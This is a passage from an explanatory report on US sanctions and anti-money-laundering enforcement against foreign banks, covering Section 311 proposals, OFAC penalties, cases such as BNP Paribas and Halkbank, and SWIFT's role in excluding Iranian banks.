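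Although a proposed rule under Section 311 is not binding, the Banque Misr notice led Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law firm's blog, to advise American banks to add the branches to their screening systems and draft warning letters to other foreign banks. National Law Review's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026) likewise said that prudent institutions would not wait for a final rule. A New York bank that closes an account early loses some fees, but one that waits may have to explain to its regulator why it kept serving a bank the Treasury had publicly accused.

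Depositors face a similar choice. They lose little if they withdraw their dollars at once, but if they wait, the bank may no longer be able to send dollars anywhere, or other depositors may have taken its cash. Even a bank with good loans can fail this way, because depositors can withdraw their money faster than the bank can collect its loans.

In September 2005 the Treasury proposed the fifth measure against Banco Delta Asia, a small family-owned bank in Macau, alleging that it had helped North Korean agencies launder drug money and circulate counterfeit dollars. Depositors withdrew about a third of the bank's deposits within days. Macau's government took over the bank and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. The United States had not frozen any of the money itself, and FinCEN didn't issue the final rule until March 2007.

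That spring the United States agreed to let North Korea have the $25 million back as part of nuclear negotiations. Commercial banks were unwilling to handle the money, even with Washington's encouragement. It eventually moved through the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's central bank in June. FinCEN repealed its rule against Banco Delta Asia in 2020, after the bank had sued.

ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, collapsed even faster. On February 13, 2018, FinCEN proposed the fifth measure and accused ABLV of moving billions of dollars in corrupt proceeds through shell companies and handling business linked to North Korea's weapons programs. EnterpriseAM's *How correspondent banking works* (2026) cites the EU's Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, as saying the proposal set off a sudden wave of withdrawals. Ten days after the proposal, the European Central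 Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail. The bank went into voluntary liquidation that year, although the United States had not issued a final rule.

ABLV's case is good evidence that a proposal can start a run, because the withdrawals came quickly and a European authority, rather than the bank's owners, blamed the proposal. A proposal might not have the same effect on another bank, since ABLV depended heavily on foreign customers who used it for dollar business. Four days after the proposal, Latvian investigators also detained the governor of the country's central bank in a separate corruption case, which may have made the run worse.

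MBaer Merchant Bank, a Swiss private bank, is a less clear case. FinCEN proposed to close its correspondent accounts in February 2026. RegAlert's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding MBaer Merchant Bank AG* (2026) summarizes the allegations that MBaer laundered money for Venezuelan corruption schemes and illicit Russian and Iranian business, and that its internal controls were weak. But Swiss proceedings against MBaer had begun in 2024, so clients and other banks had reason to worry long before FinCEN acted. A fair estimate of the proposal's effect would compare withdrawals just before and after it, and allow for any Swiss decision in the same weeks.

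The Banque Misr branches did not suffer the same immediate collapse. The UAE's central bank ordered an urgent review (Ata, *Banque Misr under urgent UAE review following US money-laundering concern*, 2026), but the branches kept providing banking services, according to Outlook India's *Banque Misr UAE Branches Targeted By US Over Alleged Iran Links*, which cites Reuters. In late September, the rating agency Fitch expected only a limited effect on the parent bank's credit rating because the branches account for less than 5 percent of its assets and income, according to EnterpriseAM. The measure was still a proposal in mid-October.

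The difference is probably who owes the depositors their money. A branch is part of its parent bank, so the Dubai depositors have a claim on a large bank owned by the Egyptian state, whereas ABLV had no such parent. FinCEN expressly excluded the rest of Banque Misr from the finding, and Egypt's central bank quickly pointed this out.

FinCEN has since proposed the same treatment for United Bank Limited, a Pakistani bank, again limiting the proposal to branches in one country, the UAE. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Cutting UAE Branches of Pakistan-Based Bank From U.S. Correspondent Banking* (2026) dates the proposal to December 2 and reports more than $775 million in suspected Iranian business since January 2024.

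### FBME's day in court

FBME Bank was incorporated in Tanzania but did most of its business in Cyprus. In July 2014 FinCEN found the bank to be of primary money laundering concern and proposed the fifth measure. FinCEN cited at least $875 million in suspicious wire transfers through American correspondent accounts over several years. Within days Cyprus's central bank took over FBME's Cyprus branch. FinCEN issued a final rule a year later, and FBME sued.

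Christopher Cooper, a federal judge in Washington, suspended the rule in August 2015, the day before it was due to take effect. He found that FinCEN had probably broken the law by failing to disclose unclassified evidence it relied on, and by not properly considering milder options such as conditions on FBME's accounts. FinCEN disclosed more material, took new comments and issued a second rule in 2016. Cooper sent it back because FinCEN had not properly answered the bank's criticisms of its statistics on suspicious transactions. FinCEN supplied a fuller explanation, and Cooper upheld the rule in April 2017.

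FBME's lawsuit forced FinCEN to disclose evidence and explain its reasoning, something a designated person like Nabizada found much harder to achieve. But the litigation lasted nearly two years, and by its end FBME had lost the business it had sued to protect. Cyprus revoked the branch's license in December 2015, while the American rule was still suspended, and Tanzania closed the bank in May 2017.

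### Whether the procedure is fair

Critics object that a bank can fail before it can answer the accusation. The comment period doesn't fully meet this objection because FinCEN publishes the finding along with the proposal. In the Banque Misr notice, FinCEN had already found the branches to be of primary money laundering concern when it asked for comments on the proposed rule. It welcomed comments on every aspect of the rule, but its three specific questions were about the choice of measure, the warning letters and the extent of banks' checks, not whether the finding was correct.

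A bank also has little chance of getting a court to intervene at this stage, since courts generally review only final agency decisions and a proposal isn't final. FinCEN can also defeat a lawsuit by withdrawing the proposal, as the owners of Banca Privada d'Andorra found. FinCEN announced a finding and proposal against their bank in March 2015. Andorra's authorities took over the bank almost immediately, and its Spanish subsidiary filed for insolvency within a week. FinCEN withdrew the notices early the next year, saying that Andorra had dealt with the danger. The courts then dismissed the owners' lawsuit, chiefly because there was no notice left to strike down.

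The Treasury answers that it must act quickly and that a proposal has limited legal effect. American banks may lawfully keep an account open until the final rule takes effect, and the accused bank can submit evidence in the meantime. FinCEN said the 30-day comment period for the Banque Misr branches balanced public notice against the danger of letting illicit transfers continue. It assumed that some of the branches' business was legitimate but judged that the laundering risk outweighed it.

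This answer is stronger for Banque Misr than for a bank like ABLV. A large state-owned bank can lose some dollar business in one country and survive to argue its case, but a small bank that depends on dollar deposits may be in liquidation before the comment period ends, so its right to comment is worth very little. FinCEN knows by now that its proposals can cause runs. The statute requires it to consider the effect on legitimate business, and an honest estimate has to include the damage that publishing a proposal may do.

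Secrecy before the announcement is harder to justify for a Section 311 finding than for an OFAC designation, because a target warned of a designation could empty its accounts before they were frozen. The fifth measure freezes nothing and is meant to make the foreign bank take its dollar business elsewhere. FinCEN could therefore give the bank's home regulator a few days' private warning to arrange emergency cash or a takeover. Some suspected launderers might learn of the finding and move to another bank, and insiders might withdraw their deposits first. But these are smaller harms than letting money escape an OFAC freeze, and the warning would give ordinary depositors a better chance of keeping access to their savings.

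## Penalties and prosecutions that make banks obey

A New York bank might earn $30 for passing on a $10 million payment. If the payment breaks US sanctions, OFAC can fine the bank up to $20 million, even if nobody there knew anything was wrong. If someone did know, the Justice Department can prosecute both the bank and the employee. The two agencies often work on the same case, and a company can have to pay both.

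### Civil liability without intent

IEEPA's penalty section (U.S. Code, *Penalties*, 2023) makes it unlawful to violate a sanctions rule, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to "cause a violation". Civil penalties don't require intent or even knowledge.

TradeStation, an online brokerage, broke the rules largely by accident. According to Mondaq's *OFAC settles violations of sanctions involving prohibited securities trading*, an employee switched off the software that blocked users in certain places, installed an update and didn't switch the software back on. A new program had disabled the backup, and the automated test that should have caught these faults also failed. TradeStation reported the resulting 481 apparent violations itself and paid $1,110,661.

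Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In January 2025, OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) raised the fixed amount to $377,700. It remains there because agencies calculate the yearly increase from October's consumer prices, and a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 figure. In *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, White House budget director Vought (2026) therefore told agencies to keep the old amounts.

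The government has ten years to bring a civil or criminal sanctions case, up from five before April 2024, according to OFAC's *Guidance on Extension of Statute of Limitations* (2024). The longer period doesn't revive cases that had already expired, but a bank may now have to answer for a payment long after the people who handled it have left.

### How OFAC calculates a penalty

OFAC sets a base penalty according to whether the case is "egregious" and whether the company disclosed it voluntarily, then adjusts that penalty. The last column applies the rules to a single $10 million payment.

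| Type of case | Base penalty for each violation | A $10 million payment |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | Half the transaction's value, up to $188,850 | $188,850 |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | An amount from a schedule that rises with the transaction's value, up to $377,700 | $377,700 |
| Egregious, disclosed | Half the statutory maximum | $10 million |
| Egregious, not disclosed | The statutory maximum | $20 million |

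For a large payment, disclosure halves the base penalty, but a finding that the case is egregious multiplies it by more than fifty. OFAC bases that finding mainly on whether the company acted willfully or recklessly and whether its managers knew what was happening, according to JD Supra's *Applying OFAC's Sanctions Enforcement*. It also considers the harm to the sanctions program and the company's size and experience. A bank therefore has a strong reason to keep records showing that it took a warning seriously, even if it reached the wrong conclusion.

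OFAC has wide discretion after that. OFAC (2026) announced in February that an American who had helped manage Syrian real estate companies would pay $3,777,000 for 20 apparent violations. OFAC considered the case egregious, and the person hadn't disclosed the violations. If the $377,700 figure applied to each violation, the base penalty was $7,554,000, and the settlement was half of that.

A settlement can be far below the maximum penalty. In 2025 the brokerage Interactive Brokers faced a theoretical maximum of $5.2 billion for serving customers in sanctioned places and other violations. Its base penalty was $60.1 million, and it settled for $11.8 million, according to *$11.8 Million Penalty for Years-Long Sanctions Violations*. The maximum gives OFAC bargaining power, but it is a poor guide to what a cooperative company will pay.

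### Extreme Networks

Extreme Networks, an American maker of networking equipment, settled with OFAC and the Justice Department on October 27, 2026. Its Russian subsidiary had sold equipment to MMZ Avangard, which makes missiles for Russia's S-300 and S-400 air defense systems. OFAC didn't add Avangard to the SDN List until June 2022, after the sales had ended, but a listed company owned most of it, so the 50 Percent Rule already blocked it.

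The orders named another Russian company as the customer. Extreme's compliance staff screened all nine orders in OFAC's case, and seven contained email addresses or the delivery address of Avangard, the missile maker, according to National Law Review's *Sanctions Due Diligence Failures Lead to OFAC Settlement*. When staff asked why a distributor had supplied Avangard's website, the distributor called it a mistake and sent a different one. Extreme approved the orders, and OFAC concluded that the company had recklessly disregarded the rules.

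The penalty follows from the matrix in four steps:

1. Nine violations at $377,700 each give a maximum of $3,399,300. This assumes that no order was worth more than $188,850, since OFAC would otherwise have used twice the order's value.
2. OFAC found the case egregious, so it started from that maximum instead of the value of the sales.
3. It accepted Extreme's disclosure as voluntary and halved the figure to $1,699,650, the base penalty that Legal 500's *OFAC Settlement, DOJ NPA Highlight Russia Sanctions Risk In Acquisitions* (2026) reports.
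4. It took off another 10 percent because Extreme had improved its controls and had no recent record of violations. That left $1,529,685.

If OFAC had judged the case not egregious, the base penalty would have been about $244,000, half of what Extreme earned from the sales. The Justice Department put those earnings at $487,860.92 and required Extreme to forfeit that sum and pay a fine of the same size. OFAC then credited the fine against its own settlement.

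| What Extreme pays | Amount |
|---|---|
| To OFAC, after a credit of $487,861 | $1,041,824 |
| Criminal fine | $487,861 |
| Forfeited proceeds | $487,861 |
| Total | $2,017,546 |

Extreme therefore pays about four times what it earned from the sales, besides its legal costs.

The agencies disagreed about the disclosure. An Extreme employee complained in April 2022 that the company was selling to Russian military manufacturers, but an internal investigation didn't confirm it. That October, a Reuters journalist approached the company with new evidence. Extreme wrote to the Justice Department days before Reuters published *U.S. firm supplied networking tech to maker of Russian missiles*.

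Under its guidelines, OFAC considers whether a company reported a violation before a government agency discovered it, and Extreme had. The Justice Department also requires the company to report before there is an "imminent threat" of exposure, and Extreme reported too late for that. According to Bracewell's *Horseshoes, Hand Grenades, and Voluntary Self-Disclosure*, the department normally declines to prosecute a company that reports in time, cooperates fully, fixes the problem promptly and has no aggravating circumstances. Instead, it treated Extreme as its first "near miss" under a March 2026 policy and signed a non-prosecution agreement, in which a company accepts conditions and prosecutors don't file charges.

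The Justice Department's test gives companies a better reason to investigate early, because a company that waits until a journalist calls has little left to disclose. But it still makes sense to give some credit for a late report, because without it Extreme might have waited to see how much the article proved.

### Willful violations and foreign banks

A criminal conviction requires proof that the defendant acted willfully. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which regulation it broke. If a banker deletes "Tehran" from a payment order so that banks in New York won't stop it, the deletion is good evidence of willfulness.

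IEEPA's maximum criminal fine is $1 million, and a person can also go to prison for up to 20 years. Other federal laws let courts fine a company twice what it gained from a crime and confiscate the money involved, so a bank can owe billions of dollars.

Foreign banks are usually charged with causing a violation or conspiring to cause one. If a Paris bank sends $5 million through New York for an Iranian customer and leaves out the customer's name, the New York bank unknowingly provides a service to Iran, which the embargo forbids. The Paris bank isn't a US person, but it caused the New York bank's violation. Congress added both offenses to IEEPA's penalty section in 2007.

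OFAC can use the same theory in civil cases against companies that aren't banks. In December 2024 Aiotec, a German supplier of industrial equipment, agreed to pay $14.55 million. OFAC (2024) said that Aiotec had conspired to cause an American company to indirectly sell Iran a plastics plant located in Australia, and that the payments had passed through US financial institutions.

### BNP Paribas

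In 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA and the Trading with the Enemy Act. It admitted moving more than $8.8 billion through the United States between 2004 and 2012 for sanctioned Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, most of it for the Sudanese.

BNP moved Sudanese payments through regional banks that had accounts with its Geneva office and did little in the transactions except pass the money on. A Sudanese client's money went first to one of these "satellite banks", which then sent the dollars through New York. The American bank saw a payment from the satellite bank and had no reason to connect it with Sudan.

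BNP also told other banks to leave sanctioned clients' names out of payment messages. It sometimes split a payment into two messages, sending the customer's details directly to the receiving bank and only a bank-to-bank MT 202 to New York. Until SWIFT introduced a fuller version in 2009, an MT 202 didn't have to identify the original payer or the final payee. BNP's compliance staff had warned about the satellite banks years before the practice ended, but managers kept the business.

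BNP forfeited $8.83 billion and paid a $140 million fine, for a total of about $8.97 billion. The forfeiture roughly equaled the value of the payments BNP had moved, though its profit on them was a small fraction of that. The federal government shared the money with New York state and Manhattan's district attorney. BNP also pleaded guilty to state charges of conspiracy and falsifying business records.

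New York's banking regulator, the Department of Financial Services, also imposed a penalty that BNP couldn't settle with money. For all of 2015, it barred BNP's New York branch from clearing dollars for certain business lines, including oil and gas finance in Paris, Geneva and Singapore. For two years, it also barred BNP from clearing dollars in New York and London for unaffiliated banks. BNP kept its access to the dollar because it could send the affected payments through an American bank, but this meant asking a competitor to handle payments for some of its best customers.

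The regulator required 13 employees to leave, but American prosecutors charged none of them. BNP's admissions also helped private plaintiffs. In October 2025 a New York jury awarded more than $20 million to three Sudanese refugees who argued that BNP's services had helped their government commit atrocities. BNP said it would appeal.

### Halkbank

Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, fought its case instead of pleading guilty. Turkey bought Iranian oil and gas, and US rules required the proceeds to stay in restricted accounts that Iran could use only for approved trade. Prosecutors alleged that Halkbank helped Iran take out about $20 billion, first through gold exports and later through fake sales of food and medicine. Some of the money passed through American banks.

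Prosecutors started with people they could arrest. Agents arrested Reza Zarrab, a gold trader at the center of the scheme, when he flew to Florida on a family holiday in 2016. He pleaded guilty and testified against Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a Halkbank deputy general manager whom agents had arrested in New York. A jury convicted Atilla in January 2018, and a judge sentenced him to 32 months in prison.

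A grand jury indicted Halkbank itself in October 2019. The bank argued that American courts couldn't try a company owned by a foreign state. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act doesn't cover criminal cases, but it sent a remaining argument back to the appeals court. That court rejected the argument in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in October 2025.

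The trial never took place. In March 2026 the Justice Department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would drop the charges if Halkbank met conditions. Banking Dive reports that the agreement barred Halkbank from transactions benefiting Iran and required it to hire a monitor to review its compliance. The agreement included no monetary penalty or admission of guilt, according to Christensen (2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Deal With Halkbank Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group* (2026) reports that the judge, Richard Berman, asked prosecutors to explain the deal and cited the objections of a group representing American terrorism victims.

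The monitor, Ernst & Young, found no violations of the agreement, according to Reuters' *Judge formally ends US prosecution of Turkey’s Halkbank after Trump deal* (2026). On June 10, prosecutors asked Berman to dismiss the charges "with prejudice", which prevents them from bringing the charges again. Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited American foreign policy interests, including efforts to free hostages and resolve the conflict in Gaza. Turkey had helped with both. Berman dismissed the case on June 17, according to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank* (2026).

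The next day, federal prosecutors dismissed the charges against Loyal Bank, a small offshore bank in Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The bank had paid $2 million under its own deferred prosecution agreement, according to Willkie's *Federal prosecutors dismiss criminal indictments against Loyal Bank* (2026). The comparison isn't exact, because Loyal Bank's case wasn't about Iran, but the bank had no government that could help with a ceasefire.

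The case still harmed Halkbank, which spent more than six years under indictment. After the dismissal, its chief executive said he expected better access to foreign funding, according to Middle East Online's *Halkbank cleared as US judge dismisses landmark Iran sanctions case*. Even so, other state-owned banks can reasonably conclude that their governments may be able to bargain over a prosecution.

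### Reaching records and money abroad

A foreign bank's files may be the only evidence of who was behind a payment. American prosecutors ordinarily ask the foreign government for help, which can take months or years and may fail. Since 2001, 31 U.S.C. 5318(k) has provided a faster way by letting the Treasury Secretary or the Attorney General subpoena any foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States, even for records it keeps abroad.

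At first the subpoena could cover only records related to the correspondent account. In 2021 Congress extended it to any account at the foreign bank, if the records concern certain investigations or a forfeiture case. The bank can ask an American court to cancel the subpoena, but a conflict with its own country's secrecy law can't be the only grounds. If the bank neither obeys nor goes to court, the government can order its American correspondents to close its accounts within ten business days. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the government threatens to use the chokepoint effect to extend the panopticon effect.

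In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt orders that fined three Chinese banks $50,000 a day each until they gave prosecutors their records on a Hong Kong company. The company was suspected of moving more than $100 million for North Korea's state-run Foreign Trade Bank. Two of the banks had American branches. The third had only correspondent accounts, so prosecutors subpoenaed its records under section 5318(k). The banks had argued that Chinese law forbade them to hand the records directly to American investigators.

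A related forfeiture law, 18 U.S.C. 981(k), lets prosecutors take money held abroad. It treats a deposit at a foreign bank as though it were in that bank's American correspondent account. Prosecutors can then seize an equal amount from the correspondent account without proving that any particular dollar moved from one account to the other.

In 2011 FinCEN named Lebanese Canadian Bank in a Section 311 finding for allegedly laundering drug money for a network linked to Hezbollah. Another Lebanese bank bought most of its business, and $150 million of the price went into an escrow account at a third bank, Banque Libano-Française, in Beirut. An American warrant had no force there, so in August 2012 US prosecutors seized $150 million from Banque Libano-Française's correspondent account in the United States.

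Prosecutors hadn't accused Banque Libano-Française of anything. The seizure left it $150 million short in the United States, but it could recover the loss by reducing what it owed on the escrow account in Beirut. The law is designed to shift the loss to the depositor in this way, and generally only the depositor, not the foreign bank, can contest the seizure. Lebanese Canadian Bank settled in 2013 by giving up $102 million.

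### How much the government collects

The yearly totals depend heavily on a few cases. The table's first column of amounts covers OFAC's civil penalties and settlements. The second is Paul Weiss's estimate of all federal and state penalties and seizures for sanctions and money laundering violations, a much wider category.

| Year | OFAC | All authorities |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $43 million | $3.88 billion |
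| 2023 | $1.54 billion | $3.96 billion |
| 2024 | $49 million | $3.55 billion |
| 2025 | $266 million | $940 million |

British American Tobacco and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance accounted for about 96 percent of OFAC's penalty total in 2023. In 2024, TD Bank paid about $3 billion over failures in its money laundering controls, so most of the wider total for that year had little to do with sanctions. In 2025, OFAC took 14 enforcement actions, and one penalty against the investment firm GVA Capital made up $215 million of the total, according to *The State of OFAC Sanctions Enforcement in 2025-26* (Carey, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026).

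Carey and colleagues also found that OFAC concentrated in 2025 on "gatekeepers" outside banking, such as private equity firms, real estate companies and lawyers. The large banks may be getting less attention because they obey the rules better than they used to, or because OFAC has found easier cases elsewhere. The totals don't show which explanation is right, because they count only violations that the government found and chose to punish.

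### Whether penalties change what banks do

A large penalty can deter a bank even if the bank is unlikely to pay it. Suppose a bank earns $30 on a forbidden $10 million payment and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying the maximum penalty of $20 million. Its expected penalty is $20,000, so the payment makes no commercial sense. But a banker who wants to keep a profitable client may not make that calculation, especially if the penalty would come ten years later and shareholders would pay it.

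*On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit finance. The largest sanctions cases against European banks fell in those years, so fear of penalties could explain the retreat. A simpler possible explanation is that small accounts in poor countries stopped earning enough to cover the cost of checking them.

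Some of this caution harms people who have broken no rules. In *Broken Relationships*, Borchert, De Haas and colleagues studied firms in emerging Europe whose banks lost correspondent accounts as international banks responded to stricter enforcement of financial crime rules. The firms' exports fell, and higher domestic sales made up for only part of the loss. A penalty can make banks more careful without making them better at telling sanctioned customers from honest ones.

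Other research gives reason to doubt that fines are large enough. Köster and Pelster (2017), in *Financial penalties and bank performance*, examined 671 penalties against 68 banks from 2007 to 2014. Penalties reduced pre-tax profits but had no clear effect on after-tax profits, partly because banks could deduct some of them. Banks with larger penalties had higher stock returns, perhaps because investors were relieved to see cases closed or thought the misconduct had earned more than the fines cost. But most of these penalties weren't for sanctions violations, and few resembled BNP's.

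Banks can also move business to places with weaker rules. Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch (2023), in *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses*, found that banks in Germany reduced their business with sanctioned countries. Some of their foreign affiliates, which German sanctions didn't bind, increased theirs, especially where money laundering controls were weak. The study measured responses to sanctions, not fines, but it suggests that banks pay attention to which legal entity is at risk. This helps explain why American authorities want foreign banks to answer for any payment from anywhere in their group that reaches New York.

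Banks appear to fear losing access to New York more than they fear a fine. On August 6, 2012, New York's Department of Financial Services accused Standard Chartered, a British bank, of hiding Iranian transactions and threatened to revoke its state license. The bank's shares fell by about 16 percent the next day, erasing roughly $17 billion of its market value. Eight days after the accusation, the bank agreed to pay the regulator $340 million, so investors had evidently feared something much worse than a fine of that size.

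Standard Chartered didn't fully comply right after its 2012 settlement. In 2019 it paid about $1.1 billion to American and British authorities, and OFAC's part of the case included payments as late as May 2014. Most of the conduct came before the settlement, so the second case doesn't prove that the first one failed. But the bank took well over a year to close the gaps, which suggests that a head office can't immediately control every branch, even when its executives fear punishment.

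Together, the studies cited here support the limited claim that banks respond to enforcement, and respond strongly when their dollar business is at stake. None of them separates the effect of sanctions penalties from that of other regulation. A convincing study would have to compare similar banks that faced different risks of punishment.

### What settlements leave undecided

A bank that expects to lose its license if it loses at trial will probably settle, even if it has a good legal defense. Critics object that much of the government's power over foreign banks therefore rests on legal theories that judges have seldom tested. Susan Emmenegger, a Swiss law professor, has argued that clearing a payment through a correspondent account is too weak a connection to justify American jurisdiction under international law. Settlements leave that question unresolved, and OFAC's often don't even establish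 that a violation occurred. Extreme, for example, admitted nothing to OFAC, though it admitted responsibility for the same conduct in its agreement with the Justice Department.

OFAC has had mixed results when companies do challenge its penalties in court. In 2017 an appeals court partly sided with OFAC against Epsilon Electronics, a California company that sold car stereos to a distributor in Dubai. The court agreed that OFAC didn't have to prove the goods reached Iran if Epsilon had reason to know they were meant to go there. But it found that OFAC hadn't adequately explained its conclusions about five of the shipments. OFAC and Epsilon later settled for $1.5 million, down from a penalty of about $4 million. OFAC also fined ExxonMobil $2 million for signing contracts with Rosneft, the Russian oil company, because Rosneft's sanctioned chief executive had signed them too. In 2019 a federal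 judge in Texas canceled that fine because OFAC hadn't given fair notice that this was illegal.

Atilla's appeal was the most direct test of the theory used against foreign banks. In 2020 the appeals court ruled that planning to avoid secondary sanctions is not a crime under IEEPA, but it upheld his conviction because the evidence also showed a conspiracy to make American banks provide services to Iran. A jury and an appeals court have therefore supported the main charge against foreign banks. The court didn't have to decide whether a bank should forfeit the full value of every payment, as BNP did, and the dismissal of the case against Halkbank removed the best chance to test these theories in a bank's trial.

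## What the institutions add to the position

American banks handled the world's dollar payments for decades before the US government made much use of that position. The political scientist Drezner, in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, points out that Treasury officials resisted the first financial sanctions because they thought sanctions would be counterproductive, and were later surprised by how powerful the measures were. This history fits Farrell and Newman's claim that a hub gives power only to a state with institutions that can use it, but it fits equally well with the idea that officials were slow to notice the power they had. Cases in which the hub stayed the same and something else changed are more informative.

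### SWIFT before and after 2001

In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company, and that investigators should ask the banks that had sent them. According to Farrell and Newman, SWIFT resisted government pressure for much of the 1990s and grew so dominant that the European Commission ruled in 1997 that it held a monopoly.

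After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury concluded that it could lawfully subpoena SWIFT's records. SWIFT kept a second copy in a Virginia data center, which made the demand harder to refuse. SWIFT complied in secret until the New York Times revealed the arrangement in 2006.

The subpoenas rested on IEEPA's power to investigate, which dates from 1977, and on the emergency President Bush declared over terrorism in September 2001. So both the hub and the statute already existed in 1992, but the government lacked a declared emergency that covered the data and an office determined to get it. The case supports the claim that position isn't enough, and suggests that a statute isn't either.

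The comparison is still loose because the task force could only make requests, whereas the Treasury could compel. Nobody knows how SWIFT would have answered an American subpoena in 1992. The attacks also changed what bankers were willing to do, so SWIFT might have agreed to a request in October 2001 even without a subpoena.

A later change also tests the theory, because it forced the Treasury to negotiate for records it had previously been able to demand. At the end of 2009 SWIFT reorganized its data storage so that messages between European banks stayed in Europe. The Treasury still had its statute and its analysts, but those records were now outside American jurisdiction and a subpoena no longer reached them. It needed an agreement with the European Union, and the European Parliament rejected the first version in February 2010. The Obama administration sent senior officials, including Secretary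 of State Hillary Clinton, to argue for the program. A revised agreement took effect that August, with the EU's police agency checking each American request. European governments had a reason to accept it because the United States shared what it found.

### Removing Iran's banks in 2012 and 2018

In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT. An American pressure group, United Against Nuclear Iran, began campaigning publicly against their access to it in January 2012. On February 2 the Senate Banking Committee approved language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT itself. In March the EU prohibited messaging companies from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them, and its chief executive said the EU's decision had forced it to act.

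SWIFT had been under Belgian law since the 1970s, so Europe had the better claim to control it. Farrell and Newman explain Europe's inaction by its fragmented financial regulation and its lack of an office like OFAC. But the EU adopted the necessary law about six weeks after the Senate committee's vote, which suggests that European governments had lacked the will to exclude Iran more than the means. By 2012 they were worried about Iran's nuclear program and under pressure from Washington, and we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

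The EU lifted the ban under the 2015 nuclear agreement. When Trump left that agreement in 2018, the EU opposed him and updated its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that November anyway. It said it was protecting the stability of the financial system, but Farrell and Newman treat the decision as a response to the threat of US sanctions.

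The exclusion of Iranian banks from SWIFT in 2018 counts against part of their theory, which expected the United States to need its allies' agreement to exclude anyone. The United States succeeded without that agreement, probably because large banks own and direct SWIFT, and those banks need their accounts in New York. But this was a mild test of European resistance. The EU never ordered SWIFT to keep the Iranian banks connected, and SWIFT lost little business by obeying the United States because many international banks had already stopped dealing with them.

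### Watching the internet without closing it

Farrell and Newman compare finance with the internet because the United States is central to both. They cite an estimate that 70 percent of the world's web traffic passes through data centers in Northern Virginia. After 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA) exploited this heavily. It obtained foreigners' data from American technology companies through its PRISM program, and copied traffic from undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet. Michael Hayden, a former head of the agency, called this a "home game".

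The US government made much less use of its power to exclude countries from the internet. It had let the industry regulate itself since the 1990s, and no agency could order internet companies to cut off a country as OFAC can order banks to. When a US official wanted Twitter to postpone a technical shutdown during Iran's protests in 2009, he could only ask. But successive administrations also believed that an open internet helped American companies and spread democracy, so it is hard to tell from the government's behavior whether it lacked the authority to cut countries off or didn't want to.

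American sanctions already applied to technology companies, and officials wrote exceptions so that those companies could serve Iranians. If a service needs an exception to stay open, the government has some power to close it. But IEEPA wasn't enough to ban TikTok, and Congress had to pass a separate law. TikTok is an imperfect example because banning an app at home uses control over the American market, not over a hub that other countries depend on. The comparison supports the claim that watching a network and excluding people from it need different legal powers, and that a government may have only one of them. This claim is narrower than the one Farrell and Newman make.

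### One hundred days against Iran

The Treasury's Operation Economic Outcast used almost every part of the sanctions system at once, after more than a year of pressure. By November 2025 the administration had sanctioned over 170 vessels for carrying Iranian petroleum, and Iran had offered a German buyer a discount of $17 a barrel, as Schuler reports in *Treasury Expands Iran Sanctions Targeting Shadow Fleet and Military Oil Network* (2025).

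The United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran then struck ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports in April, according to Cyprus Mail's *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran’s economy are working* (2026). The Treasury announced its first wartime campaign, Economic Fury, on April 14 (NTD, *Operation Economic Fury*, 2026). A June 17 memorandum between the two governments led to the short-lived oil license. After the truce failed, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent launched the larger campaign on August 24. Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026) says the campaign aims to reopen the strait and reach a durable peace agreement.

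The Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026) describes the moves through October 1, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Operation Economic Outcast Expands Focus On Iran’s Oil And Shadow Banking Networks* (2026) describes those of November.

| Date in 2026 | What the Treasury did | Power it used |
|---|---|---|
| August 24 | Exposed five more sectors of Iran's economy to sanctions, designated nearly 60 targets and suspended licenses | Secondary sanctions, designation, licensing |
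| August 28 | Proposed closing the US accounts of Banque Misr's UAE branches and designated the manager of Bank Melli's Dubai branch | Section 311, designation |
| September 4 | Designated Golden Global, a Turkish investment bank | Designation |
| September 8 | Designated 27 Iranian airlines and advised banks how to spot illicit purchases of aircraft parts | Designation, guidance to banks |
| September 10 | Announced a presumption against new licenses and publicized rewards for informants | Licensing, information gathering |
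| October 1 | Designated the A7 Network, a Russia-linked payment network, and proposed banning transfers that involve its sub-agents | Designation, Section 9714 |
| November 20 and 23 | Designated oil brokers, then more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and individuals | Designation |
| December 2 | Proposed closing the US accounts of United Bank Limited's UAE branches | Section 311 |

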